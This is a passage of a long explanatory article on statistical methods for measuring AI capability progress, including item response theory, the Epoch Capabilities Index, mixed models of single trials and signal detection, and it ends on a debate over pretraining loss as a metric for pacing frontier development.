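Accuracy depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the test. A model with an ability of 1 scores 73% on items of difficulty 0 but 27% on items of difficulty 2. An IRT analysis should give it the same ability from either set, as long as other models' answers show how much harder the second set is. Separating ability from difficulty also leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. With 100 models and 1,000 items there are 100,000 probabilities of success, but the Rasch model calculates them all from 100 abilities and 1,000 difficulties.

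Truong and Koyejo call the data a response matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each item and the results in the cells. In the first stage, calibration, researchers find the abilities and item parameters that make those results most probable. A new model then has to answer only some of the items, and software can pick each item to suit the current estimate of the model's ability. Truong and Koyejo point out that in tests of agents, each row represents a model together with its scaffold, so the estimated ability depends partly on the scaffold.

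### How the mix of items sets the steepness

Five models have evenly spaced abilities of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. They take three benchmarks that differ only in their mix of item difficulties. Every item has a discrimination of 1 and no chance of being answered correctly by guessing.

| Ability | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items have difficulty 0 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
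| Difficulties spread evenly from −4 to 4 | 9% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 91% |
| Half the items at −4, half at 4 | 25% | 44% | 50% | 56% | 75% |

On the first benchmark, the two middle steps add 38 points each and the two outer steps add 10 each. On the second, every step adds between 18 and 23 points, so progress looks almost steady. On the third, scores rise little over the two middle steps, because the models already solve nearly all the easy items and can solve very few of the hard ones. Anyone who tested only the last four models on the third benchmark would see gains of 6, 6 and 19 points and might report a sudden acceleration.

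All three cases use the same metric, so the mix of items alone can bend a curve. Converting the averages to log-odds would straighten the first curve but not the third, whose last step would still be nearly four times the size of the one before. An IRT analysis of the individual answers would recover equal steps from all three.

*A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off benchmark designers face between these shapes when the number of questions is fixed. Questions of similar difficulty make the test very sensitive to ability within a narrow range. Questions of varied difficulty cover a wider range but leave few at each level, so the results are noisier.

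### How overlapping benchmarks share one scale

Few models are tested on all the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy before the newest models appear. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by treating each benchmark as one large item. It applies the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, σ(α(C − D)), with one capability C for each model and one difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark. The slope partly reflects how varied the benchmark's items are. For example, the evenly spread benchmark above gives scores close to those of a single item with a slope of 0.5, which would be 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88%.

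A small example shows how the formula links models that have no test in common. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 73% | not tested |
| Model Q | 88% | 27% |
| Model R | not tested | 50% |

With a slope of 1, the log-odds of a score equal C − D. If X has a difficulty of 0, then P has a capability of 1 and Q has a capability of 2. Q's log-odds on Y are −1, so Y has a difficulty of 3. R scored 50% on Y, so its capability is also 3. R is therefore two units ahead of P, even though R has the lower score.

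The result depends on the slopes. If Y had a slope of 2, the same scores would put both Y's difficulty and R's capability at 2.5. Q's scores alone cannot determine both Y's slope and its difficulty, but adding a second model's scores on the same two tests could. The method therefore needs many models with scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The original fit estimated 253 unknown numbers from 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. It left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

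No amount of data can determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding a constant to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. The 2025 paper fixed both the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a value of 150 has no absolute meaning.

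Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an index of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an index of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at an index of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

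If the index rose at a constant rate, models would take almost three times as long to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML as on ARC-AGI.

### From compute to ability to score

The index uses no information about compute. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong and colleagues add it, forecasting scores with two equations:

θ = a × log(compute) + b

score = average of σ(d × (θ − z)) over the items

The usual two-step method, which uses the loss on the correct answers as an intermediate quantity, fits seven constants for every combination of model family and benchmark. Once calibration has supplied the item parameters, the IRT version fits only a and b for a new family.

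The data came from the DataDecide models, which have 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Each of their 6,612 snapshots had answered 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers used the probability the model gave to the correct option, which carries much more information than whether the answer was right or wrong. In a simulation of the simplest IRT model, probabilities from two test-takers were enough to recover the item difficulties almost exactly, compared with at least 64 test-takers when the data were only right or wrong. But the simulated probabilities were accurate to about one percentage point and followed the logistic curve, and real data may not meet either condition.

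After calibration, each new snapshot had to answer only 50 questions per benchmark, or 500 in all. This is 98.7% fewer than the full set. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 99.9%, which would be right if each snapshot answered 50 questions in total. The 98.7% figure also excludes calibration, in which snapshots from five of the 25 training-data mixtures answered every question. With calibration included, the study needed roughly a fifth of the answers that testing every snapshot on every question would have required.

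Truong and colleagues then repeated DataDecide's test, using small models to predict which of two data mixtures would produce the better large model. On ARC Challenge, ARC Easy and MMLU, their method did as well as the usual one, which is based on the probability of the correct answer. On CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, it did better than all the alternatives. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it showed no useful trend.

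They attribute the failures to items that are too alike. The standard deviation of item difficulty is 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.55 on ARC Challenge. But similar difficulty cannot fully explain the failures, because items that all have difficulty 0 are very informative about models with abilities near 0. The items must also discriminate weakly or be badly matched to the models' abilities.

In the test most relevant to emergence, Truong and colleagues split each benchmark by difficulty, estimated models' abilities from the easy items alone and used them to forecast the curve for the hard items. The forecasts generally followed the true curves. The method also worked from ARC Easy to ARC Challenge, where the abilities estimated from each benchmark had a correlation of 0.99. However, the difficulty estimates for the hard items came from models that had already answered them. If every model scores zero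 on a benchmark, calibration can show only that the items are too hard for all of them.

A smaller experiment applied the method to repeated sampling, with 12 models and 120 questions. With 50 attempts per question, the method usually estimated pass@k more accurately than putting each question's observed success rate into the formula. But the team had removed questions with extremely low success rates, which matter most for pass@k when k is large.

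### Does the extra step improve forecasts?

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used data on 38 models and six benchmarks to compare forecasts made with and without a general measure of ability as an intermediate step. The one-step methods used an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The two-step methods used a straight line to predict a measure of ability from compute or date, and then an S-shaped curve to predict the score from that measure.

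One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Elo ratings are estimates of a latent ability, with the opponent's rating taking the place of the item's difficulty. A model with a 400-point lead has 10 to 1 odds of winning. The other measure was PC-1, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Pimpale and colleagues excluded the benchmark they were forecasting from that sum.

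They divided the models into four groups by release date and forecast each later group from the earlier ones. The table gives the root mean square error, in percentage points, for the models that were the best of their time.

| | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting through PC-1 cut the error of forecasts from release date by a third, but predicting from compute through Elo was the least accurate method. This was despite a good fit to past data: across the whole dataset, straight lines from either compute or release date explained at least 91% of the variance in leading models' Elo and PC-1. The comparison of methods is noisy because each group contained only a few leading models.

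### What the link function assumes

An ability scale can correct for the mix of items only if the link function is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried both a logistic link and one in which the score rises linearly with capability until it reaches 100%. The logistic link explained 86% of the variance in scores and the linear one 87%, and both had a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

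The choice of link determines which score increases count as equal gains in capability. Under the logistic link, a rise from 50% to 73% on any one benchmark is the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%, but under the straight link it is more than three times as large. If both links fit the data equally well, we can't tell from the data which is right.

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that the link function determines these intervals. He accepts that another link function would not change the broad picture much, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. He is more concerned that the method fits every benchmark with the same curve, only shifted and stretched. The benchmark above with half its items at −4 and half at 4 does not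 fit this pattern, because its curve has a plateau in the middle.

Researchers can drop the rule and assume only that scores rise with ability. This approach, Mokken scaling, fits far more kinds of data, but the abilities it produces are ordinal. At the other extreme, the Rasch model gives each unit of ability a fixed meaning in log-odds. The index lies between the two because its slopes vary by benchmark, so one more unit of capability adds 0.08 to the log-odds on WeirdML and 0.21 on ARC-AGI.

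Even a perfect fit to the Rasch model doesn't determine which scale to use, for the same reason as in the threshold model. If θ rises by 1 every year, a chart of θ is a straight line and a chart of e^θ is a curve that grows 2.7-fold every year, but both scales fit the answers equally well. Lewis adds that the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly may not rise in proportion to what people mean by ability.

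### One ability or several

A single index also assumes that models better at one kind of task are usually better at the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* supports this. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73 overall and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

The agreement is incomplete. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component in the scores and a second of borderline significance, which combined strength at agentic tasks with weakness in vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models often have this profile. The index's errors show a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did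 better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

A single ability scale is much harder to defend when the data include humans as well as AI models. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and score near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on GPQA and struggle with the puzzles, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) therefore fits four abilities, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-ability model predicted left-out scores far better than a single-ability model did. However, the data included nine levels of human skill, so the improvement doesn't show that four abilities are needed to compare AI models with one another.

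Estimating more abilities also requires more data. Only 6% of the cells in the Lab's table contained a score, and each run of the fit produced a different set of abilities until the Lab added two assumptions. It assumed that human experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. The second assumption builds some of the expected progress into the estimates. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. None of the leading models had recent scores on the older question-answering tests, so the assumptions largely determined their estimated ability there.

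An item can also be harder for one model family than for another of equal ability, which psychologists call differential item functioning. Every lettered question is easier for models that have learned to match letters with options than for equally knowledgeable models that have not. If one family saw some of the questions in training, those questions become easier for that family alone. The fit then gives the family a higher ability estimate or treats the difference as noise.

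*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for a related problem, companies tuning their models to particular tests, by estimating capabilities once from benchmarks that companies publicly report and once from benchmarks they do not. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, slightly less than the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result is weak evidence of such tuning.

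### Scores near the floor and the ceiling

Like the log-odds scale, IRT cannot add information to scores near 0% and 100%. For n similar items with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, the standard error of an estimated ability is about

1/√(n × p × (1 − p))

where p is the probability of success. With 100 items, the error is 0.2 units at 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 1.0 at 99%. A model that gets all 100 items wrong could have any sufficiently low ability, and the estimate then depends on whatever the researchers assumed beforehand. This is the usual situation on the flat part of an emergence curve. Epoch AI now includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

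New benchmarks have the same problem when scores are near zero, because such scores give little information about the slope. If the best model scores 2%, the benchmark's difficulty is 3.9 units above that model's capability with a slope of 1, but only 1.9 units above it with a slope of 2. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks for this reason.

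The wrong floor or ceiling also distorts the estimates. A formula with a slope of 1 and no guessing floor places every model that scores 25% on a four-option test at 1.1 units below the test's difficulty, however weak the model is. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and the formula will place it only 2.9 units above the difficulty. The Policy Lab's version sets a guessing floor for each benchmark but not yet a ceiling.

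### Checks that can expose a bad fit

The most direct way to check a latent-ability model is to predict scores that were not used to fit it. Leaving out random scores tests whether it can fill gaps in the table. Forecasting the scores of later AI models from earlier ones, as Pimpale and colleagues did, is harder and closer to how people use these curves.

Plotting the errors can show what is wrong with the fit. Errors that share a sign within a model family point to an ability the analysis leaves out or to items that favour that family. Errors that change sign as ability rises suggest that the link function has the wrong shape. To check a single item, researchers can compare models from different families that have the same estimated ability. If one family still succeeds much more often, the item does not measure both families in the same way.

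Researchers can also estimate each model's ability twice, once from the easy items and once from the hard items. The two estimates should agree within their margins of error. Researchers also need to test the margins by checking that about 90% of new scores fall inside the 90% intervals. The Policy Lab found that its own intervals were too wide.

Refitting with other benchmarks or another link function shows which conclusions depend on those choices. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the estimated yearly gain of the best models mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, around a main estimate of 0.55. A claim that progress has sped up also needs to be checked by refitting with different link functions.

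Some of these checks need the answers to individual questions, which many benchmarks do not publish. The index uses only each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any new answers.

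## Modelling single trials instead of averages

A benchmark average reduces thousands of trials to one number and discards which items a model solved and how often. Researchers can instead analyse the trials themselves, with one row of data for each attempt by each model at each item. This shows whether a jump in a capability curve occurs on every item or only on some, though researchers must still choose a scale for measuring performance.

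### What an average hides

Suppose four models of increasing size attempt two benchmarks, each with 100 items. The table gives their success rates over many attempts.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A, every item | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Benchmark B, items 1–20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Benchmark B, items 21–40 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Benchmark B, items 41–60 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
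| Benchmark B, items 61–80 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Benchmark B, items 81–100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average on either benchmark | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

A smooth average can hide jumps on individual items. The average scores on benchmarks A and B both rise in a straight line, but every item on A improves steadily, while every item on B that changes jumps from never solved to always solved.

A 50% success rate on a single item can also have several causes. The model may succeed at random on half its attempts. It may always succeed with one wording of the prompt and always fail with another. Or, if researchers trained several copies from different seeds, half the copies may always succeed and the rest always fail. Retrying helps in the first case and rewording the prompt in the second, but neither helps a copy that always fails. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and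 Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, similarly criticise average accuracy for overlooking both the randomness of models' outputs and the differences between items.

Averages also give more weight to tests with more items. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Its average over all the items is 78%, close to the reasoning score. The *HiBayES* analysis weights the two domains equally and puts overall performance midway between them, at roughly two thirds. Equal weighting is also a choice, but the result no longer depends on how many items each test contains.

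### A formula for single trials

A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) is a statistical formula for data of this kind. A simple version for capability curves is

log-odds of success = model effect + scale effect + item effect + item-by-scale effect

or, in symbols,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = m + b × x + u + v × x

Here p is the probability that a model solves an item on one attempt, and x is the model's scale, such as the number of tenfold increases in training compute over the smallest model.

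The scale effect, b × x, is how much models improve on a typical item as they grow. The item effect, u, is how easy the item is when x = 0. The item-by-scale effect, v × x, is how much more or less models improve on this item than on a typical one. The model effect, m, is how much better or worse a model does than its scale predicts, perhaps because of its training data.

Each model has only one size, so unconstrained model effects could reproduce any curve without a scale effect. To prevent this, the fit treats them as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates its spread. Statisticians call such quantities random effects. The item terms u and v are also random effects, while b is a fixed effect, and "mixed" refers to this combination. When an item has few trials, the fit relies more on the other items and moves that item's estimates towards the average.

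The item-by-scale effect, v, can represent a jump confined to some items. If a few items have a large v, their success rates climb steeply while the rest improve slowly, but the log-odds of those few items still rise linearly with x. An abrupt change at a certain size requires another term, w, which is added to an item's log-odds only once x reaches a threshold. In the table, b is 1 and the threshold is x = 3, or 1,000 times the compute of the smallest model.

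| Compute relative to the smallest model | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary item (u = −3, v = 0) | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Fast-improving item (u = −6, v = 2) | 0.2% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Item with a jump (u = −3, v = 0, w = 4) | 5% | 12% | 27% | 98% |

If a model leaves out the item-by-scale effect, a few fast-improving items can be mistaken for an acceleration on all items of that kind. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, advises researchers who test interactions on repeated measurements to let the relevant effects vary between participants or items.

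*AI Cartography* (2026) measures how consistently model size affects leaderboard scores. It lets the effect vary between benchmarks, architectures, contributors and types of deployment, then divides the square of the average effect by the total variance of these differences. The same ratio could be calculated for items. If the average effect is 1 and its standard deviation across items is 0.5, the ratio is 4, and about 2% of items get harder as models grow. With a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 0.25 and 31% of items get harder.

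Researchers can also drop the scale term. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compared six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, by giving each version its own effect and allowing for differences between tests and items. This approach estimates how far apart the versions are, but does not test whether their scores follow a smooth trend.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

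A GLMM can also show how far a result extends beyond the items in a benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions of the same kind.

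The model of size 2 in the first example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an evaluator lets it try each item once. If the evaluator repeated the test with the same items, the score on benchmark A would vary with a standard error of 4.9 points, while the score on benchmark B would not vary. If the evaluator used 100 new items of the same kind, both scores would have a standard error of 4.9 points. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, gives 4.9 points in every case. This is correct for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy on B.

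Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. An accompanying article, NIST's *New Report*, compares the 95% confidence intervals for some of the models on GPQA-Diamond. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula gave much wider intervals than a method that accounts for repeated attempts at each question. For generalized accuracy, the usual formula again gave the widest intervals and the GLMM gave the narrowest, with the repeated-attempts method in between. The accuracy estimates hardly differed between methods. The GLMM gains precision by making extra assumptions about the data, so the gain is only useful if those assumptions hold.

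Intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, a rise between neighbouring points on a capability curve may be well established for the questions in the benchmark but uncertain for similar questions.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the tested models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Despite the similar averages, results on the table problems varied more from one question to another, and less across answers to the same question, than results on the logic problems.

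The GLMM also estimated the difficulty of each question. In GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Such labels may therefore be unreliable for splitting a benchmark into easy and hard items to look for hidden progress.

### False interactions in psychology

Psychologists had already found that analysing averages could be misleading. In 2008, the psycholinguist Florian Jaeger re-examined an experiment by Inbal Arnon on how well 24 children understood Hebrew relative clauses. These were either subject clauses ("the girl who saw the nurse") or object clauses ("the girl whom the nurse saw"), and contained either a full noun or a pronoun. The accuracies in the table come from *Engaging the stats-for-psycholinguistics literature*, a replication of Jaeger's analysis.

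| | Full noun | Pronoun | Gain in accuracy | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject clauses | 89.6% | 95.7% | 6.1 points | 0.94 |
| Object clauses | 68.9% | 84.3% | 15.4 points | 0.89 |

Analysis of variance, a standard test for comparing averages, indicated that pronouns helped more in object clauses (p = 0.005). A logistic regression on the 696 single answers found no such interaction (p = 0.92), and adding effects for each child and item made little difference. Jaeger concluded that the interaction was spurious.

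Analysis of variance assumes that answers vary equally in every condition, which is false here. The variance of a single answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 69% accuracy but only 0.04 at 96%. Correcting for this would not make the gains of 15.4 and 6.1 points equal, however. The interaction is removable, and it disappears in the logistic regression because log-odds are a different scale from accuracy. The regression's estimate of the interaction is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.95 to 1.06, so pronouns could still have helped twice as much in one type of clause as in the other.

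The psychologist Peter Dixon gave a reason for preferring log-odds in another 2008 article, which the reading notes *Models of accuracy in repeated-measures designs* (2009) summarise. In a theory of choice from the 1960s, correct and incorrect responses each have a strength, and

P(correct) = correct strength/(correct strength + incorrect strength)

The log-odds of a correct response then equal the logarithm of the ratio between the two strengths. Doubling the strength of the correct response always adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds. The same doubling raises accuracy from 50% to 67% or from 90% to 95%, so two equal effects look unequal. Dixon also warned of the opposite error, where a real interaction looks like two equal gains in accuracy.

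A language model that picks a one-token answer at random according to its probabilities follows this rule exactly, because it calculates those probabilities from strengths in the same way. Dixon's reason therefore applies well to such answers, but it is much weaker for computer programs or long calculations, where success depends on many tokens.

### Estimating sensitivity and bias together

For yes-or-no questions, researchers can replace log-odds with probits and estimate sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c) in one step. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) uses the formula

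P(yes) = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × s)

where s is ½ for signal cases and −½ for noise cases. The probit of the hit rate is then b₀ + b₁/2, and the probit of the false-alarm rate is b₀ − b₁/2. The difference between them is b₁, which is therefore d'. Their average is b₀, which is therefore −c.

In the tutorial's example, a person in a memory experiment recognised 116 of 150 old words and wrongly claimed to recognise 40 of 150 new ones. The ordinary formulas give a d' of 1.37 and a c of −0.06. The regression gives almost the same values, with 95% intervals of 1.07 to 1.68 for d' and −0.22 to 0.09 for c. The person could clearly tell old words from new ones, but the data show no clear bias towards answering "old" or "new".

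Adding the scale of the model, x, extends the formula to capability curves:

P(yes) = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × s + b₂ × x + b₃ × s × x)

Here b₂ is the change in a model's readiness to say yes as scale increases, and b₃ is the change in its sensitivity. In the earlier signal-detection example, the five models' accuracy climbed only because their criterion moved steadily from −4 to 0. The fit for those models would give b₂ = −1 and b₃ = 0, and so would attribute the whole climb to bias.

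The coding of s affects what b₀ means. *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* (Samara, 2026) codes noise as 0 and signal as 1, which makes the intercept the probit of the false-alarm rate. For the person in the memory experiment, the intercept would be −0.62 instead of 0.06, and anyone who took it for −c would wrongly conclude that this person was reluctant to say yes.

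Samara's tutorial concerns people at speed-dating events who judge whether their partners are interested in them. Some partners attract more yes answers from everyone, whether or not they are interested, so the model includes a random effect for each partner as well as for each judge. A test of detecting AI-generated images would likewise need a random effect for each image, because a photograph might look artificial to every model.

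### Testing an apparent jump

To find out whether a jump is real, researchers first need complete records. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a program that reads a spreadsheet in which each row lists an item, a condition, a score and, optionally, the run. For a capability curve, the spreadsheet also needs the model's compute, the prompt wording and the training seed. If researchers keep the full answers, they can rescore them with another metric. The analysis must also account for which rows belong together. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, gives each prompt a random effect because the models being tested answered the same prompts repeatedly under different conditions.

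Researchers can fit competing formulas to the same trial records. A smooth formula gives the log-odds a constant slope, b. A breakpoint formula adds the term h × max(x − t, 0), which changes the slope to b + h once x passes t. A step formula adds a fixed amount at t. The more flexible formulas will always fit the existing data at least as well as the smooth one, so the comparison must penalise flexibility. Luettgau and colleagues use WAIC, which estimates how well a formula would predict new data.

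That penalty may be too lenient if the researchers chose t after looking at the curve. They can run a stricter test by generating many artificial datasets from the smooth formula and searching each one for its best breakpoint. If these breakpoints are often as large as the one in the real data, the evidence for a change of pace is weak.

The next check repeats the comparison with other link functions. Suppose a model's exact-match score is e^(−L × loss), as in the 2023 argument about compounding errors, and that doubling the model's size halves the loss. The table starts with a model for which L × loss is 8.

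| Relative model size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.03% | 1.8% | 13.5% | 36.8% | 60.7% |
| Log-odds | −8.0 | −4.0 | −1.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| −ln(−ln(exact match)) | −2.1 | −1.4 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

With enough trials, a logistic analysis would show progress slowing, because the first doubling adds 4.0 to the log-odds and the last adds only 1.0. Under the transformation in the bottom row, which corresponds to a log-log link, every doubling adds the same amount. A breakpoint that appears under one reasonable link and disappears under another is not good evidence that the model changed.

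The most demanding test of a formula is whether it predicts the results of larger models that were left out of the fit. WAIC calculated over trials mainly measures how well a formula would predict more trials by the same models, which is much easier. Researchers should therefore fit both the smooth and the breakpoint formula to the smaller models, hold the estimates fixed, and compare both sets of predictions with the larger models' results.

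*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) ran this type of check on models that grade other models' answers. The team fixed its GLMM for each judge, collected 100 new batches of judgements and simulated 500 datasets from each fit. The team checked 36 quantities describing how a judge's verdicts depended on its earlier ones, and 34 fell within the 95% prediction intervals. But the new batches came from the same judges, so this was an easier test than forecasting a larger model.

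Even this test can't detect every jump. If the breakpoint lies beyond all the smaller models, their data contain no sign of it, so the breakpoint formula can't predict it. The first evidence of a jump would then be that a smooth forecast failed. Researchers could follow up by rescoring the answers with a continuous metric and checking which items caused the change.

### Where the method falls short

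Every GLMM assumes a link function, and several may fit equally well. Most GLMMs also assume that random effects are normally distributed. If accuracy jumps on 10% of items and improves slowly on the other 90%, the item-by-scale effects form two groups, which a normal distribution describes poorly. The fit may then pull the estimates for the 10% towards the average and understate the jump. Plotting the estimated effects can reveal the two groups, but only if each item has enough trials.

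Many published evaluations contain too little detail to model single trials. The position paper *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* argues that total scores can't show whether items distinguish between models or whether irrelevant factors drive the results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that GLMMs of this kind remain largely absent from AI evaluation. In its comparison of four methods on a test of agents, the GLMM gave the most stable estimates as the amount of data changed.

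Sparse data can also make different models look the same. Luettgau and colleagues propose treating two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But a model that solves 5 of 10 items has a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 76%, which contains the 57% to 63% interval of a model that solves 600 of 1,000. The rule would treat these models as equivalent, even though the first could be far better or far worse than the second. Similarly, failing to find a breakpoint in a few noisy results doesn't show that progress was smooth.

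The number of model sizes is often the main limit on how precisely a jump can be estimated. Suppose four models at equally spaced sizes deviate from the trend by a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, and the researchers know in advance that any jump will fall between the middle two. Even with unlimited items and trials, the standard error of the jump is 1.1, because all of a model's trials share the same deviation. The jump would have to be about 2.2, equivalent to a rise in accuracy from 10% to 50%, to reach twice its standard error. With 16 sizes, the standard error would fall to 0.5. Training four models at each of the four sizes would lower it to about 0.56, provided that differences between training runs cause all of the deviation.

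## Loss, capability indexes and time horizons as measures of frontier progress

The choice of metric became a matter of AI policy in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers track their progress by pretraining loss and agree on levels that none of them would pass until people could understand and monitor the models better. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling-laws paper, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Progress sped up in 2024 when judged by capability indexes and task length, but it hardly moved until 2026 when judged by OpenAI's loss.

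### The case for loss

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a general predictor of text, and later training as drawing out abilities the predictor already has. OpenAI therefore tracks pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and its published figures are measured on a sample of its own code that it kept out of training.

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to this level |
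|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Models of 2026 | below 0.8 | 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

If the loss uses natural logarithms, the third column, e^(−loss), is the geometric mean of the probabilities. It rises by only a few percentage points between models with very different abilities. OpenAI gave its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began with a model whose value in this column was about 0.76.

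OpenAI's list is weaker evidence for a threshold than the experiments of Du and colleagues, because it is a single sequence of models whose later training also improved. Du and colleagues followed several models through training and found that exam scores rose at about the same loss in each. Mowshowitz accepts that mathematics improved as loss fell, but asks how much of the correlation comes from everything improving over time.

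Pachocki's stronger argument is that loss stays informative for longer than benchmarks do. Understanding AI cites MMLU as an example of a saturated benchmark. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating. Judged by MMLU alone, progress nearly stopped, but the same two models are more than 11 points apart on Epoch AI's capability index. Loss might also give early warning of abilities that nobody is testing for, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training begin.

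Pachocki concedes that loss has four drawbacks as a measure of progress. Companies measure it on different text and train on different mixtures of data. It doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what models can do. And nobody knows how low loss can go, because part of any text is unpredictable.

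The interpretation of a falling loss curve depends on its floor, which is unknown. If the floor were 0.6, a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a third of the reducible loss, the part above the floor, and a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of what remained. If the floor were 0.3, the same drops would remove a sixth and a fifth, which is almost steady progress. Pachocki expects small drops near the floor to correspond to large gains in intelligence, but no one can say when that will start without knowing the floor.

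### What loss leaves out

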